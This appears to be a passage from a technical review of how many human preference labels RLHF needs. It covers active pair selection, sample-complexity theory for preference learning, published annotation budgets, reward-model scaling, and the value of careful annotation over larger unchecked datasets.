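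The same experiments show why win rates alone are weak evidence for any selection method. When the judge was DeBERTa, a small, outdated model, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while their scores on the standard tests fell by over 10 points. A method can therefore appear to need fewer labels because its policy learns sooner to win comparisons scored by a poor judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a much better basis for a judge, but the tenfold reduction in labels would be more convincing if tests that don't depend on Gemini showed the same result.

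### The cost of looking for better pairs

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, each round of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random pairs. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge can label more pairs in seconds, but easier to justify with human annotators. Suppose each response has 500 tokens, and generating a million tokens costs 5 dollars. Writing 16 responses instead of 2 adds 7,000 tokens, or about 3.5 cents per comparison. If an annotator earns 20 dollars an hour and takes three minutes per comparison, each label costs a dollar. Saving 4% of the labels would then pay for the extra responses.

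Trainers can reduce computation by deciding which prompts are worth using before generating any responses. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate how much each prompt would contribute to training and generate responses for only a small share of them. This cut computation to a third on models of up to 8 billion parameters, without making the training less effective.

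The saving also depends on how long annotators take. Chosen pairs are likely to need more careful reading than random ones, because the selection removes many of the easy decisions. If each one takes 50% longer to judge and half as many are needed, total annotation time falls by only a quarter. None of the simulated savings include this extra time, because a simulator takes the same time on every pair.

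The choice of annotator can matter as much as the choice of responses to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a review from April 2026, describes methods that select the pair and the annotator together. If the reward model gives two responses equal odds of being better, a label from someone who is right 87% of the time carries about 0.44 bits of information, compared with 0.19 bits from someone who is right 75% of the time. Giving the most uncertain pairs to the more accurate person would therefore more than double the information in each of those labels. But "accurate" usually means agreeing with the researchers, so this could also narrow the range of preferences that the reward model learns.

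### Trying it with human annotators

The main tests on language models, by Dwaracherla, Liu, Asghari, Oh and their colleagues, all used simulated annotators. Christiano and colleagues did send chosen pairs to people, but used simulated labels to compare chosen pairs with random ones. Lightman and colleagues also used simulated labels to measure the saving from selecting solutions for step-by-step marking. Outsiders can't easily use published data to test selection with human labels because, as Lambert notes, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

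Slow delivery of labels may also reduce the benefit. The ensemble in the Google DeepMind experiment learned from each batch of 64 answers before choosing the next pairs. A team that orders 4,000 labels at a time has to choose all the pairs with the same ensemble. If it takes those with the most disagreement, hundreds of them might test the same question, such as whether people like bullet points. Selecting one pair per prompt, as Asghari and colleagues did, keeps the prompts varied and reduces this repetition.

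A team that already has a reward model can test active selection with little extra labelling. Under the plan of 8,000 initial labels followed by batches of 4,000, the first later batch could contain 2,000 pairs chosen by an ensemble and 2,000 chosen at random. Annotators would judge them without knowing which are which. Engineers would then fit one reward model to the initial labels plus the chosen pairs, and another to the initial labels plus the random pairs. A further 1,000 random pairs, kept out of training, would be enough to reveal a difference in accuracy of about 4 percentage points. These held-out pairs must be random, because deliberately difficult pairs would make both reward models look worse than they are. The team should also record how long each comparison takes, so it can judge the saving in hours as well as in labels.

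## What theory says about the number of comparisons

Experiments measure how many labels one method needed on one set of tasks, while theorists try to prove how many comparisons are enough for every problem of a given kind and how that number grows as the problem gets harder. Their proofs assume simplified judges and policies, and the numbers they give are usually far too large for planning a budget. The proofs are more useful for explaining why some comparisons help much more than others.

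### The usual setting

The learner receives a prompt drawn at random from a fixed distribution and picks two responses. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses one of them. The learner sees the choice but not the scores behind it, then updates its policy and receives the next prompt.

The shortfall of a policy is the difference between its average reward and that of the best possible policy. Many results subtract the KL penalty from the reward before comparing the two. Three terms describe how hard it is to make the shortfall small:

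- **Sample complexity** is the number of labels that guarantees a shortfall below some error $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- **Regret** is the sum of the shortfalls of all the policies the learner used over $T$ rounds.
- **Coverage** is how well a fixed dataset represents the responses that a good policy would write.

Regret can be converted into sample complexity. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and halving it takes four times as many labels. If regret grows only as $\log T$, halving the average shortfall takes slightly more than twice as many. Regret matters most when users see the responses during training. Sample complexity is more relevant to a team with paid annotators, which cares mainly about the final policy.

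### What a fixed dataset has to contain

An offline learner can't collect new judgements on responses that are missing from its data. Suppose the best policy would give a certain answer 20% of the time, but that answer makes up 0.1% of the dataset. The ratio of the two frequencies is 200, and 10,000 labelled responses contain about ten examples of the answer. If the answer never appears in the dataset, the ratio is infinite.

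Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, proved a bound that uses a gentler measure of coverage. Their learner considers every preference function that fits the data reasonably well, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. This caution, called pessimism, stops the policy from relying on scores that the data barely support. The number of labels that guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$ is

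$$n = \frac{32\, C \log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate preference functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest possible ratio of the squared prediction error on the best policy's comparisons to the average squared error on the comparisons in the data. Worse coverage means a larger $C$, and a dataset with ten times the $C$ needs ten times as many labels.

Ye and colleagues expect $C$ to become extremely large for language models. They note that in the training runs of Bai and colleagues, the policy made its responses more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable as the starting model did. That ratio probably exaggerates the difficulty, because labels on one response also help the reward model score similar ones.

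*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) allows for such similarities by describing each response with $d$ features and assuming its reward is a weighted sum of them. The data cover a feature well if the labelled pairs often differ in it. In the earlier customer-service example, the features could be the length of an answer and its square. Comparing short answers gives some information about where longer ones stop being useful, but learning this way takes thousands of times as many labels as comparing longer answers directly.

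### How online queries relax the condition

An online learner can write the missing responses itself. In the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, one policy is the best guess so far. A second policy supplies the other half of each pair, choosing responses whose reward relative to the first policy's is most uncertain. A limit on KL divergence stops it from wandering too far for the information it gains. With no condition on existing data, the algorithm reaches an error of $\epsilon$ with a number of labels that grows as

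$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2 \epsilon^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the scores. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of features quadruples the bound, and so does halving the error.

Xiong and colleagues also analysed a simpler version that takes the second response from a fixed reference policy, usually the starting model. This version needs no estimate of uncertainty, but its guarantee requires an existing dataset with good coverage.

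Combining old and new labels can reduce the cost further. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, first proved lower bounds for using either kind alone. For any offline algorithm, some problem leaves a shortfall of at least order $d/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ labels, and the same holds for any online algorithm. Their hybrid method mixes old comparisons into each update, and its shortfall after $T$ new labels is at most of order

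$$R\,e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

Here $R$ is the range of the rewards, and $d_{\text{hyb}}$ counts the directions in feature space that the old data hardly cover. If there are 100 directions and the old data leave 10 uncovered, the product under the root falls from 10,000 to 1,000, so a tenth as many new labels give the same bound. The old responses can be poor, as long as they vary in informative ways.

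Bose and colleagues conclude that hybrid learning beats the lower bounds for offline and online learning. This is true of how the bounds grow with $d$, but their upper bound also contains $e^{2R}$, which the lower bounds lack. Even with $R = 1$, that factor multiplies the number of labels by $e^4$, or about 55, which more than cancels the tenfold saving in the example. Their experiment on an artificial problem with 500 possible responses gives some direct support, since hybrid learning that started from 500 old comparisons did better than purely online or offline methods with the same total number of labels.

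### Why a wide range of rewards is expensive

The exponential factors come from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. If two responses differ by 5 points, the worse one wins about once in 150 comparisons. If they differ by 6, it wins about once in 400. In both cases nearly every label favours the better response, so each label gives little information about the size of the gap.

For a gap $\Delta$, measuring its size with a standard error of $s$ takes about

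$$n = \frac{1}{s^2\, \sigma(\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)} \approx \frac{e^{\Delta}}{s^2} \quad \text{for large } \Delta$$

labels. The table uses $s = 0.5$.

| Gap between the scores | How often the worse response wins | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 89 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 600 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 88,000 |

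The factor $1/\gamma^2$ in the online bound reflects the same problem. Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 multiplies that bound by about 875.

A learner seldom needs to know exactly how bad a bad response is, but it needs many comparisons to rank good responses if each is compared only with bad ones. Suppose response A scores 5 points above the starting model's response and response B scores 6 points above. Against the starting model's response, A wins 99.3% of the time and B 99.8%. Telling those win rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 4,000 comparisons for each. If annotators compare A and B directly, B wins 73% of the time, and about 35 comparisons are enough.

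### Comparing against a better opponent

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to build SE-POPO, the first online algorithm whose proven sample complexity does not grow exponentially with the reward range. In each stage of training, the policy learns to beat a fixed opponent, which is the starting model in the first stage and the previous stage's policy after that.

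While the opponent is much worse than the best policy, beating it nearly as often as the best policy would requires a response that scores clearly higher than the opponent's. Each stage therefore improves the reward by at least a constant amount, and about $R$ stages bring the opponent close to the best policy. Win rates then become informative. Let $y^*$ be the best response, $y$ the policy's and $y'$ the opponent's. If $y$ scores no more than 1 point above $y'$, then

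$$r(y^*) - r(y) \le 20R\,\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

When rewards span a range of 5 points, a win rate within 0.1 percentage points of the best response's guarantees a reward within 0.1 points of the best response's.

In total, SE-POPO needs a number of labels of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7 \log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from further logarithms, with $N$ now counting the candidate reward functions. This is a large improvement only when the range is wide. At $R = 5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000, while the exponential $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000. At $R = 10$ they are 10 million and 485 million. The proof also assumes that preference probabilities are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, though Chen and colleagues extend it to more general models, and that the KL penalty shrinks towards zero as the number of labels grows.

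A separate experiment tested the choice of opponent, using repeated rounds of DPO and a reward model as the judge. After three rounds, a policy trained on pairs of its own responses beat the starting model 91.2% of the time. A policy trained on pairs that always included a response from the starting model did so 89.4% of the time. The difference in average reward was much larger, at −0.02 for the first policy and −2.63 for the second. The published table lists these two rewards the other way round, but the text and the main results indicate that they were swapped. As the theory predicts, win rates near 90% showed little of the difference between the policies.

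### When greedy sampling is enough

SE-POPO also gives the policy an exploration bonus, an extra incentive to write responses that might be better than currently estimated. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a KL penalty can make such bonuses unnecessary. The learner fits the reward to all the labels so far, computes the best policy for that estimate, and samples from it. This is called greedy sampling because the learner treats its current estimate as correct.

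In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner may permanently stop trying the best option if early bad luck makes it look poor. With a KL penalty, the best policy for any reward estimate remains random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it keeps the probability of every response within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its starting value, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. For example, if the starting model writes an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts and $\beta = 1$, the policy still writes that answer at least once in about 2,700 attempts, even if the learner underrates it as badly as possible. Later labels can therefore correct the mistake.

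Because of the penalty, small errors in the estimated rewards also cause little shortfall. Wu, Yang and colleagues use the fact that the shortfall is at most $1/\beta$ times an average of the squared error in those estimates. Suppose two responses start out equally probable, the true reward gap between them is 1, and $\beta = 1$. If the learner estimates the gap as 1.2, the shortfall is 0.0037. If it estimates 1.1, the error is half as large and the shortfall is 0.00095, about a quarter as large. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels.

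For offline learning, this gives a sufficient number of labels of

$$m = \frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta + 1}\, \frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

In this bound, $C$ compares the responses in the data with the starting model's own, so it is 1 when the data come from that model. Halving the error doubles the number of labels needed, rather than quadrupling it as in bounds that contain $1/\epsilon^2$. Earlier work had reached this faster rate for Bradley-Terry judges by using pessimism. The 2025 result shows that the simpler greedy method also reaches it, including for judges whose choices don't follow from scores. In the online setting, the regret of greedy sampling grows as $\log T$.

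The faster rate comes with a large constant. The factor in front of $C\log(N/\delta)/\epsilon$ is about 120 when $\beta = 1$ and about 79 billion when $\beta = 0.1$. A bound that grows as $1/\epsilon$ is better than one that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ once the error is small enough, but with a constant that large, this may happen only at errors far too small to matter.

Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 also avoids the problem of wide ranges. Under a Bradley-Terry judge, even the worst response then beats the best one 27% of the time. Comparisons against the starting model's responses therefore stay informative, so the online version can draw the second response in every pair from that model, a practice that Chen and colleagues warn against.

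### When exploration bonuses help

Other researchers have continued to develop bonuses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced DEPO, which calculates the bonus from past comparisons. Let $\psi$ be the difference between the features of two responses. The uncertainty about their reward gap is

$$b = c\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

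where the sum runs over past comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. With a single feature, $\lambda = 1$ and differences of size 1, the uncertainty is $c/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ comparisons. It falls to half after 3 comparisons and to a tenth after 99. A feature that no comparison has tested keeps its full uncertainty, and DEPO encourages the policy to explore it.

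The theoretical case for DEPO is weaker than its description suggests. Its general regret bound grows as $e^{O(S)} d\sqrt{T}$, where $S$ limits the size of the reward's feature weights, so it still depends exponentially on the scale of the rewards. If new comparisons vary by at least $\kappa$ on average in every direction, a second bound replaces $d\sqrt{T}$ with $\sqrt{dT/\kappa}$, plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$. But Zhang, Tang and colleagues assume that the length of $\psi$ is at most 1. The average variation over all $d$ directions then adds up to at most 1, so $\kappa$ can't exceed $1/d$, and $\sqrt{dT/\kappa}$ is never smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$. The experimental evidence for DEPO is better, though its final win rate on held-out prompts was only slightly higher than that of Chen and colleagues' method (74.1% against 73.2%).

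The $\sqrt{T}$ in these bounds is consistent with the $\log T$ for greedy sampling, because DEPO's regret is the loss in win rate against another policy, ignoring the KL penalty, while the greedy result measures reward after subtracting that penalty.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, compared greedy sampling and exploration bonuses on the same measure, again with rewards between 0 and 1. For a learner that observes rewards directly, leaving out the factors that the two bounds share, regret grows at most as

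$$\text{greedy: } e^{2/\beta} \log T \qquad\qquad \text{with a bonus: } D$$

Here $D$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a learner's estimates can fit all the earlier cases and still be wrong about a new one. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than $D$. The crossover for 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants, is as follows.

| Weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | Greedy sampling has the better bound if $D$ exceeds |
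|---|---|
| 1 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 630 |
| 0.33 | 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 billion |

The comparison for Bradley-Terry judges has the same form. With a strong penalty, the policy keeps enough of the starting model's variety for its own samples to reveal its mistakes. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the excellent answer from the earlier example could go from appearing once in 1,000 attempts to once in 22 million, and the learner would need deliberate exploration to try it again.

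In a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and direct rewards, Wang, Hong and Wang varied the penalty's strength, $\beta$, from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but adding a bonus gave lower regret when it was very weak. The strength at which a bonus starts to help will differ between methods, because the theoretical results are upper limits on regret and an algorithm can do much better than its limit. In simulations by Wu, Yang and colleagues with $\beta = 1$, methods with a bonus ended with slightly lower regret than greedy sampling.

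Language-model training often uses values of $\beta$ below 0.1, which would favour a bonus. But real training runs stop well short of the best policy for their reward estimate, so their responses stay more varied than the theory assumes. That may be one reason Oh and colleagues found random pairs so hard to improve on.

### Assumptions that fail

A Bradley-Terry judge that usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. A group of people can violate this even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no set of scores can represent the group's preferences.

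Instead of the highest-scoring policy, Ye and colleagues look for one that no rival can beat more than half the time, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. In the example, that policy produces each response a third of the time. They also suggest that reward models' accuracy of around 70% may be evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but annotators' inconsistency alone could explain much of that figure. Careless answers make large gaps harder to measure. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, distinguishing A from B by comparing each with the starting model takes about 56,000 labels per response instead of 4,000.

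The proofs also assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions, often one with a modest number of features. In practice, DEPO uses 512 features to describe responses. For an error of 0.1, $d^2/\epsilon^2$ would be about 26 million, before counting the factor for the reward range. Projects have succeeded with tens of thousands of labels, so the worst case overstates how many ordinary tasks need. If the true reward lies outside the class, the guarantees no longer hold, and more labels may only reinforce a wrong estimate.

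Finally, the theory assumes that the learner can find the exact best policy for each reward estimate. The greedy online algorithm finds a new one after every label, so 20,000 labels would require 20,000 complete training runs. The batched algorithm of Xiong and colleagues needs on the order of $d \log d$ rounds, which is thousands for 512 features. Exploration bonuses are also hard to compute exactly. Chen and colleagues dropped part of their bonus because generating the extra responses was too slow, and the version they ran produced slightly longer answers than ordinary DPO.

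### Guidance that survives

The number of labels needed should depend more on how complicated the preference is than on how large the language model is. Xiong and colleagues note that small models can judge sentiment or politeness accurately. This fits the experience of Ziegler and colleagues, who needed far fewer labels to train a model to write happier stories than they used for summaries. A team that wants to change a model's tone can therefore start by buying a small number of labels, even if the model is very large.

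Once a policy clearly beats the starting model, most new comparisons should be between its recent responses, and only occasionally against a fixed reference. New prompts and responses should cover cases that the old comparisons don't.

Before adding exploration bonuses, trainers can check how often the starting model already writes a good response. If it does so once in 20 attempts, 56% of sets of 16 responses will contain at least one good one, and ordinary sampling will probably find enough good responses. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of such sets will contain one. Trainers then need a way to seek out unusual responses, or people to write some good ones.

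## How many labels are enough

Published projects have used from 700 human labels to more than a million. Much of that variation comes from the task, since teaching a simulated robot to run takes far fewer labels than teaching an assistant to answer any question. Budgets and delivery schedules also shaped the totals, and few projects measured how much their later labels improved the model.

### Published budgets

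| Project | Task | Model trained | Labels | What one label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots | Small networks | 700 per task | Choice between two clips |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari games | Small networks | 5,500 per game | Choice between two clips |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Style of stories | 774 million parameters | 5,000 per style | Best of four continuations |
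| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | 774 million | 60,000 per dataset | Best of four summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Up to 6.7 billion | 64,832 | Choice between two summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT), 2022 | Instructions | Up to 175 billion | 33,000 | Ranking of four to nine responses |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Conversation | Up to 52 billion | About 162,000 | Choice between two replies |
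| Meta (Llama 2), 2023 | Conversation | Up to 70 billion | More than 1 million | Choice between two replies |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues (HelpSteer3), 2025 | General tasks, code and several languages | Released as a dataset | More than 40,000 | Combined verdict of several people on two replies |

These counts are hard to compare because the projects counted different things. Ziegler and colleagues had five annotators label 5% of the queries and counted every label. The average was 1.2 labels per query, so 60,000 labels covered about 50,000 queries. In the project by Bai and colleagues, a conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so their 162,000 comparisons came from roughly 40,000 conversations. Several people judged each pair in HelpSteer3, so it has several times as many judgements as pairs.

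The models also differed in their earlier training. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models on a large set of existing preferences before using any of their own labels. A team that starts from a language model without this training may need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

No comparable count is public for the newest leading models. Lambert writes that even the balance between human and AI preference data used to train them is unknown. Readers can therefore infer little from the table about how many human labels a leading laboratory buys in 2026.

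### Style tasks and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on different numbers of labels and asked people to compare their outputs. For the two style tasks, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. Annotators preferred the 5,000-label policy 48% of the time for happy continuations and 47% for descriptive ones. Performance fell only below 5,000 labels, and one poor result, for descriptive text with 2,500 labels, may have been due to an unlucky training run.

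A simulated version of the happy-text task needed many more labels. When a sentiment classifier chose the best continuation in place of a person, the policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's output. The measure may explain part of the difference, because a classifier's score registers small improvements in cheerfulness that people comparing two cheerful sentences may not notice or care about.

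The results for summaries are confusing. The table shows how often annotators preferred the policy trained on 60,000 labels to each of the others, and each policy's average ROUGE score.

| Labels | 60,000-label policy preferred, Reddit | ROUGE, Reddit | 60,000-label policy preferred, news | ROUGE, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 79% | 10.1 | 47% | 29.6 |
| 30,000 | 40% | 11.0 | 62% | 27.0 |
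| 60,000 | – | 11.2 | – | 28.7 |

The policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to the 30,000-label policy on Reddit posts and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label policy on news. If more labels always helped, it would have won every comparison, and by more against the 15,000-label policy than the 30,000-label one. Ziegler and colleagues suspected noise from differences between training runs. Comparing only one policy at each label budget is therefore a poor way to judge whether extra labels help, and this experiment doesn't show whether the last 30,000 were worth buying.

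### What each doubling adds

Reward models give a steadier measure of how much more labels help, because researchers can test them on thousands of held-out labels without training a policy. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out ones by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

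Doubling the size of the reward model helped about as much as tripling the number of labels, since $2^{1.8/1.1} \approx 3.1$. For a project with 65,000 labels, that is like adding about 137,000 more.

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was approaching the accuracy of a single person when trained on all the data. The table starts from an assumed accuracy of 70% and extends the same trend through four more doublings of the data, allowing two minutes per comparison.

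| Total labels | Labels added | Annotator hours added | Accuracy if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | – | – | 70.0% |
| 130,000 | 65,000 | 2,200 | 71.1% |
| 259,000 | 130,000 | 4,300 | 72.2% |
| 519,000 | 259,000 | 8,600 | 73.3% |
| 1,037,000 | 519,000 | 17,300 | 74.4% |

Four doublings would add 4.4 points and take more than 32,000 hours, or about 16 people working full-time for a year.

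The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the held-out labels contain mistakes too. If each label is correct with probability $p$ and the reward model is right with probability $q$, independently of the annotator, the two agree with probability

$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Even a perfect reward model, with $q = 1$, would match only a share $p$ of the labels. If every pair has a correct answer, $p$ is about 83%, as estimated earlier from the annotators' 72% agreement with each other. The 4.4-point gain would then fit below the limit, and would equal a gain of about 6.6 points when measured against the correct answers. But if people disagree only because some pairs are exact ties, no reward model can score above 72%, and the trend would stop after two doublings. The true limit is probably between 72% and 83%.

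Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations. For models with up to 52 billion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels. The trend was more regular when they trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone than when they mixed the two.

Improvement in the policy may slow down further. In simulation, Aouad and colleagues fitted a curve in which the gain over the starting model is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. If that relationship were exact, going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels would increase the gain by 3.7%, and going from 1 million to 2 million would increase it by 2.5%. The curve still fit reasonably well when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

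Simulated labels may still understate how many human labels a project needs. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, except on one task where human labels did better. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. At that ratio, a task that needs 3,300 simulated labels would need about 5,500 human ones.

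### New prompts before extra responses

Labelling a new prompt usually improves a reward model more than adding another label to an old one. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this on mathematics, using 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each. They compared reward models trained on the same number of examples, drawn either from all the questions with fewer solutions each or from fewer questions with all 40 solutions. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both give 55,000 examples. The sets with more questions consistently produced reward models that were better at picking a correct answer from several attempts.

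The labels in this experiment recorded whether an answer was correct, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about human preferences. But the same reasoning should apply to preference labels. Labels on forty responses to one request for a wedding speech can teach a reward model a lot about wedding speeches but very little about tax questions.

In the simulations by Aouad and colleagues, the number of prompts increased with the number of comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered 2 prompts, and the largest covered 1,000. Their curve therefore shows the effect of adding new prompts, not of collecting more comparisons for the same prompts.

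Each new prompt gives human annotators more to read. When prompts are short, this adds little work, and a new prompt is usually more useful than another response to an existing one. Three or four responses per prompt may be a reasonable compromise when annotators have to read a long document first.

Adding more prompts for training the policy requires no human labels. Hou and colleagues gathered over 200,000 of these prompts. Performance on mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that using 20% or 50% of the newly collected training data instead of 10% made performance noticeably worse, and suggests that high-quality prompts are scarce.

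Larger policies also gained less from a fixed reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. The same number of labels may therefore improve a large model less than a small one.

Hou and colleagues' results also qualify the advice to use a larger reward model. Moving from 9 billion to 32 billion parameters helped on reasoning tasks, but the smaller reward model gave better policies on a test of general alignment with preferences. They suggest that the larger model fitted the noise in the preference labels.

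### Datasets of millions of pairs

Public forums supply far more preferences than paid annotators can. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the models' loss on other tests during training.

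With more data, all the models got steadily better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or off-topic. On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, while the smallest didn't improve. On tests of subjective preference, every model's loss levelled off early or rose.

Returns may diminish because the first labels taught these models an easy rule and most of the later ones taught its exceptions. The rule is that people usually vote for the longer of two answers. Very early in training, a model could predict the vote 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed about the same where the longer answer had won, and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data where the shorter one had.

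This also helps explain the flat results on subjective tests. As the models relied less on length, they disagreed more with judges who liked long answers. Correcting for style narrowed the gap between models and judges, but the models still didn't improve steadily with more data. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the judges in those tests want partly different things, a difference that more votes wouldn't fix.

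Forum votes may still reduce the number of paid labels a team needs. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three smaller preference datasets, starting either from an ordinary language model or from the model trained on votes. The smallest dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 carefully checked human comparisons. The middle one, UltraFeedback, has labels from a language model, and the largest combines many public datasets. The table gives accuracy without and then with the earlier training on votes.

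| Preference pairs | Predicting human choices | Judging reasoning | Rejecting polished but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 63.3%, then 64.9% | 88.0%, then 96.4% | 78.9%, then 86.6% |
| 100,000 | 63.2%, then 63.9% | 92.4%, then 95.4% | 81.7%, then 82.9% |
| 800,000 | 66.2%, then 66.8% | 95.9%, then 96.8% | 83.4%, then 85.7% |

For reasoning and polished errors, 7,000 comparisons after training on votes did better than 800,000 without it. The larger dataset kept a small lead in predicting human choices. Without votes, going from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs added 2.9 points on that measure, or about 0.4 per doubling. This is well below the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured when every label came from the same project, but the datasets differ in much more than size, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone.

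### The case for a small, careful set

A model trained on the 7,000 human comparisons also predicted people's choices as well as one trained on the 100,000 comparisons labelled by a language model. Results like this support the argument for spending money on better labels instead of more of them.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, training on 12 million extra unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the one they started with, while adding checked pairs kept improving it.

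Many of the discarded pairs seem to have been labelled the wrong way round. When the team swapped the preferred and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, the reward model improved again. Consistent errors like these don't cancel out as a dataset grows, which may explain why even that much unchecked data was useless.

About 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the early dataset, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. That is still more than most of the human budgets in the first table. The count also understates the work involved, because the team had checked a far larger pool to produce the data.

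Their test of human annotation is more useful for planning. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model after each. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
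| Also detailed rules, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Annotators with the full set of tools had to look up factual claims and have code run before deciding, but they still made the final choice themselves. This gained 3.2 points, eight times as much as simply reading the responses. The gain from reading alone was small enough to be chance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't report how much longer the careful checks took. If they took three times as long, the same hours would produce three times as many quick labels, or about 1.6 doublings. At 1.1 points per doubling, those extra labels would add 1.7 points, still less than the 3.2 from careful checks. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make better instructions and tools the first thing to try.

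Stricter filtering doesn't always help. When Stiennon and colleagues left out annotators who agreed less often with the others, the reward model did not improve. They had already selected and trained their annotators, so even the weaker ones supplied useful labels. Public datasets collected by strangers for other purposes have had no such screening, so heavy filtering makes sense when the source is unknown. A team that has trained its own annotators has reason to keep most of their labels.

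A small set of labels also has to cover the tasks the model will be asked to do. Seven thousand high-quality labels on general questions contain few examples of legal drafting or Portuguese. A reward model trained on few labels may also be accurate on ordinary responses but easier for a policy to exploit.

### What the labels cost

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels would cost 36 dollars, or about 0.7 cents each. The estimate left out recruitment, training and checking.

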